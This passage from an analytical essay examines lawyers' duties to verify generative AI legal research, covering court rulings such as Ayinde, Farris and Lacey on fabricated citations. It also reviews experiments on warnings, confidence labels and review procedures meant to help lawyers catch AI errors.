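The same lawyers found AI useful for other tasks. Ten said it saved time and effort on routine documents, because they could edit a draft instead of starting from nothing. Some asked it for search terms or an introduction to an unfamiliar industry. One used it to find risks in a contract that they might have missed in a single reading. Using AI as a second check in this way can reduce omissions, although its own answers may also leave things out.

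Half the lawyers wanted AI to take over preparatory work, such as organising interview recordings, extracting information relevant to compliance and producing standard working papers. Three wanted it to write the first draft of an entire due diligence report, the document that sets out a company's risks for a buyer or investor. They expected to do the interpretation and final verification themselves, because they answer for mistakes.

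That division of labour is hard to maintain because lawyers will probably not read the parts of an interview that the AI leaves out. Han and colleagues warn that early AI summaries can narrow lawyers' attention in this way. They also worry that junior lawyers will lose the routine work that teaches them to recognise suspicious omissions.

Seven lawyers said they needed to see where information came from. They asked for dates, screenshots, links to official registers and footnotes that open the full text. One also wanted the tool to rate its sources, for example by marking information from an official website as 99% credible, so she could decide what to check most carefully. Such a rating could save time, but it would cover only the website's reliability. The tool's answer might still misstate what the page says, and a high rating would give her less reason to open the page.

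## What lawyers must verify, and filings in which review failed

Lawyers had to give courts accurate citations long before they had AI tools. Since *Mata v. Avianca*, courts and professional bodies have mostly applied existing duties to AI instead of creating new ones. They differ on whether a lawyer may check a tool's output less when she has good reason to trust the tool.

### The ABA's sliding scale and New York's model rule

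Formal Opinion 512, issued in 2024 by the American Bar Association (ABA), a national lawyers' organisation, applies the association's model conduct rules to generative AI. The opinion is guidance, since each state makes its own binding rules. As Williams summarises it, a lawyer needs a reasonable understanding of a tool's "capabilities and limitations", and may draw on other people's expertise to get it. How much of the output she must verify depends on the tool and the task. She may verify less if earlier testing gives her a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

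Under that standard, a lawyer might skim an assistant's summary of a lease she has already read, but open every case cited in an appeal brief.

The New York State Unified Court System's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026) took effect on 1 June 2026 as Part 161 of the state's court rules. Under its general policy, courts should not forbid lawyers to prepare papers with AI or require them to disclose that they did, because a lawyer has the same duties for every paper she submits.

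The duty to review appears in an appendix as a model rule, which each court may adopt or ignore. If a court adopts it, anyone who uses AI for a court paper, including people who represent themselves, must "carefully review" the paper and "independently ensure" that it contains no invented authorities or other made-up content. By signing the paper, they certify both that they did the review and that the paper is free of such content.

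The court system's announcement makes this duty look broader than it is. In a notice dated 2 June, the New York State Unified Court System (2026) said the new rule requires careful review by attorneys who use AI. A lawyer who relied on that sentence could easily conclude that Part 161 imposes the duty throughout the state. She would need to read the order to learn that the duty depends on the judge.

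The model rule is also narrow, because its certificate covers only fabricated content. A brief that cites a real case for the opposite of its holding arguably contains nothing fabricated. The lawyer would still be responsible for it under New York's older rules, which treat a lawyer's signature as certifying that the paper contains no false material statement of fact and no frivolous legal argument. Florida's Supreme Court chose broader wording in May 2026. According to UNC Law Library, filers there must now verify that the authorities exist and "are accurately cited".

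### Ayinde and authoritative sources

England's High Court of Justice set a stricter standard in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases together.

In the first, a junior barrister cited five non-existent rulings in a homeless man's claim against a London council. She also wrote that section 188(3) of the Housing Act 1996 requires a council to provide accommodation while it reviews a decision, although the subsection says only that the council "may" do so. She denied using AI to research or draft the claim, and the court did not decide whether she had.

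In the second case, a client suing for £89.4 million did his own legal research with AI tools and other online sources, and his solicitor submitted it to the court without checking it. Of the 45 cases cited, 18 do not exist. Many of the real cases did not contain the words quoted from them or did not support the point they were cited for. One of the invented rulings was attributed to the judge handling the application.

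The court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them to advise a client or address a court. The sources it named were the government's legislation database, the National Archives' collection of judgments, the official Law Reports and the databases of reputable legal publishers. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty, just as they are responsible for a trainee's work. The court made no exception for tools that have done well in tests.

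Source links help lawyers meet this duty because they lead to the judgment in a publisher's database, which is a source on the court's list. The assistant's summary is not on that list, even if the same publisher sells both the assistant and the database.

Publishers' databases can also temporarily contain errors. According to UNC Law Library, after Judge Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his ruling in *Mata*, both Westlaw and Lexis loaded its full text and turned the citations inside it into links. Within days, they replaced the text with an image and added disclaimers.

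A tax tribunal had suggested several ways to prompt an AI tool more safely, such as telling it not to answer when it is unsure and asking it about the weaknesses of the user's case. The High Court of Justice thought that neither of these two materially reduces the risk, and that the critical safeguard is to check the output against an authoritative source.

That safeguard applies only to what the output contains. English solicitors must also tell the court about cases and statutes that are likely to affect the outcome, but only those they know of. A solicitor whose AI assistant missed the controlling case might therefore comply with this rule and still breach her separate duty to provide a competent service.

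The court can respond to false citations with anything from public criticism to a referral to the police, and it warned that criticism alone will rarely be enough. Contempt of court, which carries up to two years in prison, requires that the lawyer knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true, so carelessness doesn't qualify. The judges referred the barrister and the solicitors responsible in both cases to their regulators. An earlier judge had ordered the barrister and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each.

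### Where the EU AI Act stops

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard its output. The article does not generally apply to lawyers' research tools.

Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. In the field of justice, Annex III of the Act lists systems meant to be used by judicial authorities, or on their behalf, to help research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to the facts. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. An assistant that a law firm uses to prepare a client's case is not on that list. If the vendor offered the same assistant to judges for deciding cases, Article 14 could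 apply to it.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the systems in Annex III. Anyone planning around either date can check it in the current consolidated text of the Act.

Lawyers in the EU therefore have to look to their professional rules and to the courts, much as American and English lawyers do.

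### Farris: six hours on the draft

In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit appointed Steven Howe, who had practised law for 40 years, to represent a man appealing part of his sentence for drug trafficking. A member of Howe's staff uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters's AI assistant, to create a first draft of the brief. Howe then worked in the same file for six hours. The judges first became suspicious because the brief he filed had the file name "CoCounsel Skill Results".

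The judges found three false quotations, one attributed to the commentary to the federal sentencing guidelines and the others to two of the court's earlier rulings. All three sources exist, but none contains the quoted words, and the judges could not find similar wording in any other relevant authority.

The briefs also misrepresented both rulings. Howe wrote that the court in *United States v. Washington* had reversed a sentence increase for a leading role in a crime, but that court had upheld the increase. He cited *United States v. Anthony* as a case that lacked evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone. That defendant had conceded that he was a supervisor, and he won on a counting question with no bearing on Howe's appeal.

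Howe admitted that he had not adequately verified the draft. He had not compared its quotations and holdings with the opinions. Looking up the two cases in a database would only have confirmed that they were real. Searching the opinions for the quoted words would have exposed all three false quotations within minutes. Catching the misstated holding in *Washington* would have taken a little reading, because the brief cited page 985 and the court's decision to uphold the sentence appears on pages 983 and 984.

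A lawyer can therefore spend six hours on a brief and check very little, because improving the argument and prose doesn't require opening the sources. Howe used the same process for his reply brief, which repeated two of the false quotations.

*Farris* is less informative about source links. The judges did not record whether the draft contained links, whether Howe opened them, or whether the CoCounsel function he used had searched for case law. But the case shows that a draft from a leading legal publisher's tool can contain invented words attributed to real authorities.

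The Sixth Circuit held that lawyers who rely on AI must carefully examine "the accuracy of every citation", even when a trusted legal technology company supplies the tool. It cited the study by Magesh and colleagues on that point. It also ruled that Howe could not leave staff to supervise AI-generated work. He lost his fee for the appeal and had to give up the case, and the court sent its opinion to the authorities that could discipline him. His client had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

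### Lacey: two firms and no check

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, C.D. Cal. (2025), a federal case in Los Angeles, two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented a homeowner in a dispute with her insurer. A lawyer at Ellis George used AI to outline a ten-page brief and emailed the outline to K&L Gates without mentioning that he had used AI. An associate there turned it into a draft. Ellis George then took responsibility for finalising and filing the brief.

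About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and nobody at either firm had checked them. The K&L Gates partner said in a sworn declaration that he had "presumed, but did not specifically confirm" that the final stage would include a proper citation check. The associate admitted that he should have checked the cases from the outline as well as those he had added.

K&L Gates had an AI policy, but it governed only the firm's own use. The firm blocked its lawyers from tools such as CoCounsel until they had completed training, and neither the partner nor the associate had access. This restriction didn't protect them when a colleague they respected emailed them AI-generated research.

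Michael Wilner, the retired judge the court had appointed to handle the dispute, found the first errors by checking the brief's sources, which the lawyers had not done. The brief quoted a passage from *National Steel Products* that strongly supported its argument, so he opened the opinion on Westlaw, and the passage wasn't there. He searched for another helpful case, *Booth v. Allstate*, by citation and then by name, and found nothing. He later wrote that the invented authorities had at least intrigued him, and that he had come close to including them in a judicial order.

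Wilner emailed the lawyers about the two citations that afternoon. Within hours they filed a new version that removed those two errors but still contained about half a dozen others. The partner had been confident that the errors were most likely limited to the two Wilner had noticed. But Wilner had looked up only a small sample of the cases, and finding two bad citations in it should have made the lawyers suspect the rest.

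The partner checked every citation only after Wilner ordered a sworn explanation. He listed ten that needed changes. He could not find two of the cases. Six other citations had quotations that were inaccurate or should not have been in quotation marks, and the last two needed only a page reference corrected or added. The list itself may contain a mistake, since it gives page 477 for the point from *National Steel Products*, while Wilner had found the corresponding words on page 483.

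The lawyers pointed out that several of the false quotations accompanied broadly correct statements of law. Wilner called this a weak "no-harm, no-foul" defence. He struck out the briefs, ordered the firms to pay $31,100, and denied the homeowner's motion for documents, although she was not at fault.

Wilner did not trace any of these errors to a particular AI tool, so they cannot be attributed to a single product. He wrote that the lawyer had used "various AI tools".

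### Meni-Siliga: the check that Irys did not make

A lawyer defending State Farm in *Meni-Siliga v. A's Contractor* thought that software had already checked her citations. CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* describes what the insurer's lawyers told the court in August 2026. The plaintiff, a Los Angeles postal worker who lost her home after a fire and a long dispute over repairs, is suing the contractor, State Farm and others.

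One of them had prepared motions with an AI tool called Irys. She wrote that she had believed Irys was tied to her firm's Westlaw subscription and had expected an "internal cite check", but she was mistaken. Eight filings contained seven citations to nonexistent cases, some wrong case names, and quotations that were not in the cases she cited. The AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, names a company called Iqidis as the alleged developer of Irys (*Incident 1658*, 2026).

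A simple lookup would have shown that the seven cases were invented. The lawyer did not look them up because she had misunderstood what the tool did. The ABA's duty to understand a tool's capabilities should prevent this kind of mistake. She could have corrected the misunderstanding by reading the product's documentation or asking the vendor.

A link to Westlaw would not have been enough either. Howe's draft did come from the company that owns Westlaw, but it contained false quotations and misstated holdings.

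The lead trial lawyer said he had not known about the AI, but accepted full responsibility for the filings. As in *Lacey*, a lawyer with authority over a document did not know how a colleague had produced part of it. The opposing lawyers found the errors, and State Farm's lawyers apologised and filed corrected versions.

### What the Charlotin database can count

Judges or opponents discovered the errors in all of these filings. Damien Charlotin's database of AI hallucination cases is the best-known collection of such discoveries, and people often cite its total to show how unreliable AI is. The highest recent figure, from a July 2026 paper by Williams, is more than 2,293 incidents worldwide. CalMatters reported only 1,922 a few weeks later, so at least one of the figures must be out of date or count something different.

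Counts of American cases vary too. In early June 2026, Charlotin's database listed 1,058, while Lexis had attached a warning about invented citations to 889 decisions and Westlaw to 797, according to UNC Law Library. People representing themselves were responsible for about 60% of the American cases in Charlotin's database, which leaves roughly 420 involving lawyers.

None of these totals yields an error rate for a tool, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with each tool and submitted without incident. Suppose lawyers used one product for 100,000 filings, 100 of which ended up in the database, and a second product for 1,000 filings, five of which did. The first product would have 20 times as many entries, but filings prepared with the second would end up there five times as often (0.5% compared with 0.1%). The actual filing counts would have to come from vendors and law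 firms.

The entries are also an incomplete record of the errors. The library's author points out that they include only those that someone caught and a court reported. Invented cases are the easiest errors to catch, so they probably make up a larger share of the entries than of all AI errors. If a brief omits a controlling case and the opponent overlooks it too, the opponent will not report the omission.

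Each entry also combines a tool's error with a person's failure to remove it, so a fairly accurate tool with careless users may appear more often than an error-prone tool with careful ones. Sometimes the tool is unknown, or the filer used several, as in *Lacey*.

For the same reason, growth in the database doesn't show that the tools are getting worse. Williams cites a study of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which software flagged about 1% of those from 2023 as containing AI-generated text, and about 18% of those from 2026. That increase in use would have produced many more cases even if the risk per AI-assisted filing had stayed the same. Courts have also become more alert to the problem.

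### Williams's critique of the rules

Williams argues that the rules require lawyers to make judgments for which nobody has given them the evidence, and matches each legal duty to a concept from research on automation. Understanding a tool's limits means having confidence that matches what the tool can do, which researchers call calibration. Verifying in proportion to the task means knowing where the tool is strong or weak. Reviewing before filing corresponds to appropriate reliance.

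A lawyer can do all this only if she has evidence of how the tool fails at her task. Williams finds no adequate body of such evidence for generative AI and reports that the New York State Bar Association has acknowledged the lack of independent studies and benchmarks.

Lawyers can hardly produce the evidence themselves. Opinion 512 lets a lawyer rely on earlier tests, but if she tries a tool on 20 questions and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. To show that it is below 1%, she would need to test about 300 questions without finding an error. She would also have to know the right answer to each one, and start again whenever the vendor changed the model.

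A lawyer's good experience with a tool may also mislead her when the task changes. Williams imagines a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarise short documents and now has it draft arguments from many long ones. In another example, the lawyer uses a tool trained on one state's law to prepare a filing in another state.

Courts and bar associations respond to the lack of evidence with procedures, such as training, written policies and mandatory review. Williams gives the example of *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi case from June 2026. The law firm's written policy required independent verification, but one of its lawyers filed invented material. The policy did not specify how much verification the tool and the task required. The case is weaker support than Williams suggests, because the lawyer may have ignored the policy, and an error rate would not have changed that.

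The comparison with electronic discovery is more persuasive. For over a decade, courts have accepted software that picks out relevant documents from a large collection. Lawyers can label a sample by hand to estimate what share of the relevant documents the software found. There is no such fixed collection to sample for a brief, and judging whether the brief is complete may take as much work as writing it.

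That difficulty leads to Williams's strongest claim, that reviewing an output cannot reveal what it leaves out, "even in principle". If so, a lawyer could review an AI-generated brief with perfect care and still not meet her duty.

### The reply: open every source

Courts have held lawyers responsible for relying on trainees, co-counsel and internet searches, even though lawyers have never known the error rates of these sources. The High Court compared AI to such sources in *Ayinde*. On this view, a lawyer who signs a filing promises that she has checked it, and she can do so without knowing the tool's error rate because she can open every source she cites. Williams concedes much of this, and notes that a lawyer, unlike an airline pilot, can examine the output before relying on it.

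The filings support the reply. Anyone who had opened the cited sources in *Farris*, *Lacey* or *Meni-Siliga* could have found the errors that the courts and opponents later identified, whether the tools were wrong 2% or 20% of the time. The duty to sign also gives lawyers a reason to check, because signing exposes them to penalties such as the $31,100 in *Lacey*.

The reply works best for errors that are obvious once the lawyer opens the source. If she checks all 40 citations in a brief and recognises every error, none will remain, whatever the tool's error rate. But if the errors are misread holdings and she recognises only 70% of them, the error rate matters. About 0.6 wrong citations would remain if the tool got 5% wrong, and 2.4 if it got 20% wrong. A lawyer who knew her tool tended to misread holdings could read passages cited for a holding more slowly or ask a colleague to read them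 too.

The disagreement also depends on which rule applies. Opinion 512 lets lawyers check less when they have grounds to trust a tool, so they need the data that Williams finds missing. *Farris* requires lawyers to examine every citation, and *Ayinde* requires them to check AI research against authoritative sources. Lawyers can follow both without knowing a tool's error rate, but the checking takes up some of the time that AI might save. Without good data, a lawyer who follows Opinion 512 would be wise to check every citation as well.

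Omissions are harder for defenders of the signature duty to answer. Williams's claim is strictly true only of the output itself, and a lawyer who opens the sources is already looking beyond it. In the wardrobe example, a lawyer who reads the whole of § 312g will find the exception that the assistant missed. A citator may lead her from a cited case to a later one that changed the rule. In both cases, though, she is lucky that the missing authority is close to one the assistant cited. If it is elsewhere, she has to search for it.

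New York's model rule avoids this problem because it requires a lawyer to certify only that her paper contains nothing fabricated, which she can establish by checking the paper's contents. If the rule applied to advice about the wardrobe, she could truthfully certify the assistant's wrong answer, because § 312g(1) and § 355 both exist and provide what the answer attributes to them. Her duty of competence would still require her to find § 312g(2).

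## Designs and procedures meant to make review effective

Better search and automatic checks lower the assistant's error rate. Warnings, labels and review forms are meant to get lawyers to check more often or to catch more errors when they do, but a design that increases checking may not help lawyers recognise an error.

In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who knew more about chatbots were no more likely to verify a chatbot's answers, but they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), a study of web search and chat, found no evidence that more extensive verification made a correct answer more likely, particularly on harder tasks. A law firm that only counts how many links its lawyers open therefore learns little about how many errors they catch.

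### Warnings and confidence labels

Warnings are meant to make users check more often, and they cost almost nothing. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an experiment at Boston University in which researchers warned some students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. The students then used it for both kinds of task. Warned students were significantly more likely to verify the summaries, but the warning had no significant effect on the mathematics problems, where checking remained rare. Some students said they already trusted AI with mathematics, and some blamed the time limit, which the researchers had included to imitate a deadline.

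Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures in their review. In one study they cite, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how much medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people in which a warning lowered trust in AI-generated information in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of a particular misleading article.

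More specific information looks more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people detect its errors in three fields. A law firm could tell its lawyers, for example, that its assistant usually finds the right case but often misstates the holding. The firm would need current data on the tool and would have to update the warning whenever the vendor changed the model.

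A confidence label is a warning attached to a single answer. In June 2025, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some answers were right and others were wrong. Each came with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, source icons with a sentence about confidence, or none of these. The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right.

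People who saw a confidence indicator rated accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average when it showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. Their average ratings were also 3.77 for correct answers and 3.62 for incorrect ones, so the arbitrary label affected ratings as much as actual correctness did. The type of indicator no longer affected trust once people learned whether the answer was right, but a lawyer has to decide what to check before knowing that.

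The experiment used screenshots, which have no links to open, so it measured participants' impressions but not whether they checked the sources. The interviews that preceded it suggest how a confidence label could make people check less often. One of the eight interviewees took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified its answer, "so I wouldn't need to do that".

### Disclaimers, highlighting and indirect answers

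Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three changes to the advice itself. They asked 400 people recruited online to each answer two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimate the number of beans in jars shown in two photographs. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. About half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong.

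One group saw the advice with a reminder to verify it. Another saw it with the least certain words highlighted in red or pink. A third saw an argument for an unstated answer and had to work out which answer it supported. The rest saw ordinary advice. The table covers the logic questions on which the advice contradicted a participant's first answer.

| Version of the advice | Followed it when it was right | Rejected it when it was wrong |
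|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 44% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting and indirect answers led people to reject significantly more wrong advice. People also seemed to follow less of the right advice, although those differences were not statistically significant. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between rejecting wrong advice and following right advice (p = 0.04), and only on the logic questions. This is weak evidence for disclaimers, because Bo and colleagues tested this balance in twelve comparisons and one such result could easily arise by chance.

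Indirect answers also took the longest to process. In the bean-jar task, people given indirect answers spent nearly twice as long on them as people given ordinary advice spent on theirs, relative to the time each person had spent on their own first estimate.

The same problem appears in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where participants overrode AI advice in 30.5% of trials. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in only 9.7%. Richer interfaces changed how often people followed the AI but did not help them distinguish correct advice from wrong advice.

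Lawyers might benefit more from highlighting than these participants did. Bo and colleagues asked participants not to consult outside sources, so those who doubted the advice could only accept or reject it. A lawyer who doubts a sentence can open the case, and loses only a few minutes if the sentence is right.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Some designs, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions, make people think before they can accept an answer. In the best-known test, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient that contributed the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave suggestions, 75% of which were right. The results cover 199 participants.

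The researchers tried three forcing designs. People either made their own choice before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it. Results did not differ significantly between the designs, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | AI with explanations | AI with a forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

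Forcing people to think recovered a little under half of the accuracy they lost on questions where the AI's suggestion was wrong, but they still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Participants also tended to trust and like a system less when they did well on the questions it got wrong, so user satisfaction is a poor way to choose a design.

Later results are mixed. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked members of the public to judge defendants' guilt from witness statements. Wrong AI assessments reduced accuracy more when people saw them before giving their own judgment. Part of that difference follows from the design, since those who judged first had not yet seen the wrong assessment. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged how likely psychiatric patients were to become violent.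 Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not much enjoy demanding thought.

The effectiveness of a review also depends on what reviewers are asked to think about. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task before judging the draft. One group identified the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Identifying assumptions reduced overreliance the most and added no mental load, but participants found it less helpful than considering changes. Doing both may have been no better than doing one, or even worse.

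For a lawyer, the equivalent question is what an answer assumes. The assistant's answer that a customer may return her made-to-measure wardrobe assumes that the right of withdrawal covers goods made to order. A lawyer who writes that assumption down has a reason to look for an exception, even though neither cited provision mentions one. This could help lawyers catch omissions, which most other designs do not address.

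### Six measures for legal work

None of the experiments cited here had lawyers check citations. The table shows the closest evidence for six measures that a firm or vendor might adopt. The times are rough estimates.

| Measure | What it should change | Closest evidence | Time it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the cited passage within its full text | Detection rate, nearby omissions | Tested in part with the public | 1 to 3 minutes per citation |
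| Show contrary authority | Detection rate, omissions | A proposal, with related tests on shoppers and readers | 5 to 10 minutes per authority |
| Mark unsupported sentences | Check rate | Tested in text editing and in a company | A few minutes per mark |
| Record the supporting passage | Check rate | A proposal, with a related test that points to a risk | 1 to 2 minutes per citation |
| Add a second reviewer who has not seen the AI's reasoning | Detection rate | A proposal, with related tests of the order in which people see advice | As long as the first check |
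| Plant errors | Nothing directly, but it measures both rates | Researchers use planted errors in experiments | 1 to 2 hours to prepare a test |

In the CSIRO experiment, short passages saved time and whole articles seemed to help with complex answers. A link that opens the passage within its full text combines the two, though CSIRO did not test this combination. In the wardrobe example, such a link would show the reader the missing exception. It would help less in a 60-page opinion, where the qualification might be 20 pages from the cited passage.

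A tool designed to show contrary authority would run a second search for rulings and exceptions that weigh against its answer, and display them beside it. Two findings suggest that this could work. In *First Impressions* (2026), shoppers became more sceptical of an AI summary when they saw it next to customers' reviews. In the misinformation experiments, debunking an article reduced its influence, while the warning alone did not. But debunking tells readers what is wrong, whereas a search may return weak or irrelevant rulings that the lawyer then has to read. If the search finds nothing, the lawyer may conclude that no contrary authority exists.

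Marks on unsupported sentences can help a lawyer decide where to look first. *Beyond the Chat* (2023) describes a text editor that warned users when a suggested edit introduced new information and helped them verify it. Users blocked 43.5% of inaccurate edits on a task with this support and 23.4% on a task without it. Even with the support, they accepted more than half of the inaccurate edits, and the difference between the tasks may explain part of the gain. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* reports a field experiment by MIT and the consulting company Accenture in which labels drew users' attention to possible errors and omissions without making the users less efficient.

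GANDR's audit approved some claims that the annotators considered weak, and left them unmarked. A lawyer who reads only the marked sentences would miss them.

Requiring lawyers to record the passage that supports a citation should lead them to check more citations, because they have to open the source to copy the words. A badly designed requirement could make them check less. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 participants checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports, and could accept each figure or flag it as wrong. When participants had to correct the figures they flagged, which made reporting an error more work than accepting it, they became less engaged and accepted more wrong figures.

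A review form should ask for the same entry whether the citation is right or wrong. The lawyer could copy the key words from the source, note whether they are the court's own, and say whether they support the sentence. The assistant must not fill in the form, because the entries would then show only that its outputs were consistent with each other. A box marked "checked" would be no better, since a lawyer could tick it without reading the source. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of software for reviewing research literature, warns that a checkpoint people merely click through gives only the appearance of oversight. After a short trial, 22 of its 63 participants already reported high trust in summaries that nobody had checked.

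A second reviewer could see only the sentence and its citation, so that she isn't swayed by the assistant's argument. If each reviewer independently catches 70% of the errors, together they catch 91%. Real reviewers will probably do worse, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose half the errors are obvious and each reviewer catches 95% of them, while the other half are subtle and each catches 45%. Each reviewer still catches 70% overall, but together they catch only 85%. Reviewing everything twice also doubles the work, so it makes sense to reserve the second check for the citations the conclusion depends on.

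### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A firm can't tell how good its reviewers are from the number of errors they report. Williams points out that if reviewers accept most AI output at first sight, the tool may be reliable or the reviewers may be lenient. The firm can distinguish between these explanations by planting a known number of errors and checking how many the reviewers catch.

A firm could test its review process by inserting errors into copies of memos from closed cases and giving them to lawyers as ordinary work. This is safer than using live documents, where a planted error might end up in a court filing. The errors should resemble real ones, including misread holdings and overruled cases as well as invented citations. A few memos should have a controlling authority removed, since the firm cannot otherwise measure how often reviewers notice an omission. If reviewers also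 record which sources they opened, the firm can see whether they missed an error because they didn't check the source or because they checked it and did not recognise the error.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of an individual lawyer's detection rate. If a lawyer catches seven of ten planted errors, her true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 89%, at 95% confidence. If she catches 70 of 100, the range narrows to between 60% and 78%. Most firms would have to combine results from many lawyers to get a sample that large, so they could compare two review forms more easily than two lawyers.

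The results may also overstate how well lawyers catch errors in ordinary work. Planting errors makes them more common than usual, and people find common targets more easily. Lawyers who know they are being tested may be more careful, too.

Another benefit is feedback, which lawyers rarely get when an error goes unnoticed. In a Wharton School experiment described by Scientific American, people deferred less to faulty AI when they received feedback on each task and cash for correct answers, but they still deferred some of the time.

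### A procedure for one memo with ten citations

Suppose the assistant expands its answer about the wardrobe into a memo with ten citations, and again concludes that the customer may withdraw. One of the rulings it cites does not exist. Two other citations are real but don't support the sentences that cite them. The memo also omits the exception in § 312g(2) no. 1.

The procedure below combines several of the measures. The times are again estimates.

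| Step | What the lawyer does | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before reading the memo, writes down the question, the date of the sale, a provisional answer and what could defeat it | 10 |
| 2 | Searches without the memo, starting from the whole of the relevant sections, a commentary and recent rulings, and lists what she finds | 40 |
| 3 | Compares her list with the memo's citations | 5 |
| 4 | Uses software to look up all ten citations | 5 |
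| 5 | Opens each passage in its full text and records the words that support the sentence, or notes that there are none | 60 |
| 6 | Checks that each authority was good law on the relevant date for the point cited | 20 |
| 7 | Gives a colleague the three most important sentences and their citations, without the memo | 30 |
| 8 | Corrects the memo and repeats steps 4 to 6 for any new citation | 10 |

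The total is three hours, including half an hour of the colleague's time, although a lawyer researching by hand would need much of that time too.

The lawyer searches first so that the memo does not influence her search. Williams reports that the New York City Bar Association similarly advises lawyers to supplement AI research with human research. Here, the lawyer reads § 312g in full and finds the exclusion. After 55 minutes she knows that the memo's conclusion is wrong, and she can discard the memo without spending an hour on its citations.

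If the memo's conclusion had been right, she would have continued. Step 4 should expose the invented ruling. If she recognises 70% of misgrounded citations in step 5, an average of 0.6 of the two would remain. If one of the two is among the three citations her colleague reviews, and the colleague independently recognises 70% as well, the average falls to about 0.4. If an independent search finds a missing controlling authority 60% of the time, there would be a 40% chance that it is still missing, and one omission can do more damage than a poor citation for a minor point.

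Each step can also fail in a way that more care at the same step would not prevent:

| Error | Steps that should find it | How it could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Invented ruling | 4 | The lawyer blames a gap in the database and keeps the citation |
| Misread holding | 5 and 7 | Both reviewers misread the passage in the same way |
| A party's claim presented as the court's view | 5 | The recorded words are genuine, and nobody notices who is speaking |
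| Overruled legal test | 6 | The cited case has a clean record, but the older case that created the test does not |
| Missing exception | 1 to 3 | It is in another part of the code, or the commentary is out of date |
| Missing ruling | 2 and 3 | It is too recent for the database, or uses words that the lawyer did not search for |

Steps 2 and 3 are much less useful if the lawyer puts her question to the same assistant again. The second search would cover the same collection and might rank the passages the same way, so it could easily miss the same exception. She has a better chance of finding it in a printed commentary or a different publisher's database, because somebody else decided what to include.

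Even a perfect search of the law would not be enough to know what to tell this customer, because the exclusion in § 312g(2) applies only if the parties have not agreed otherwise. The seller's own terms may promise that customers can return any order within 14 days. No step in the procedure would reveal such a promise, so the lawyer has to ask for the contract.
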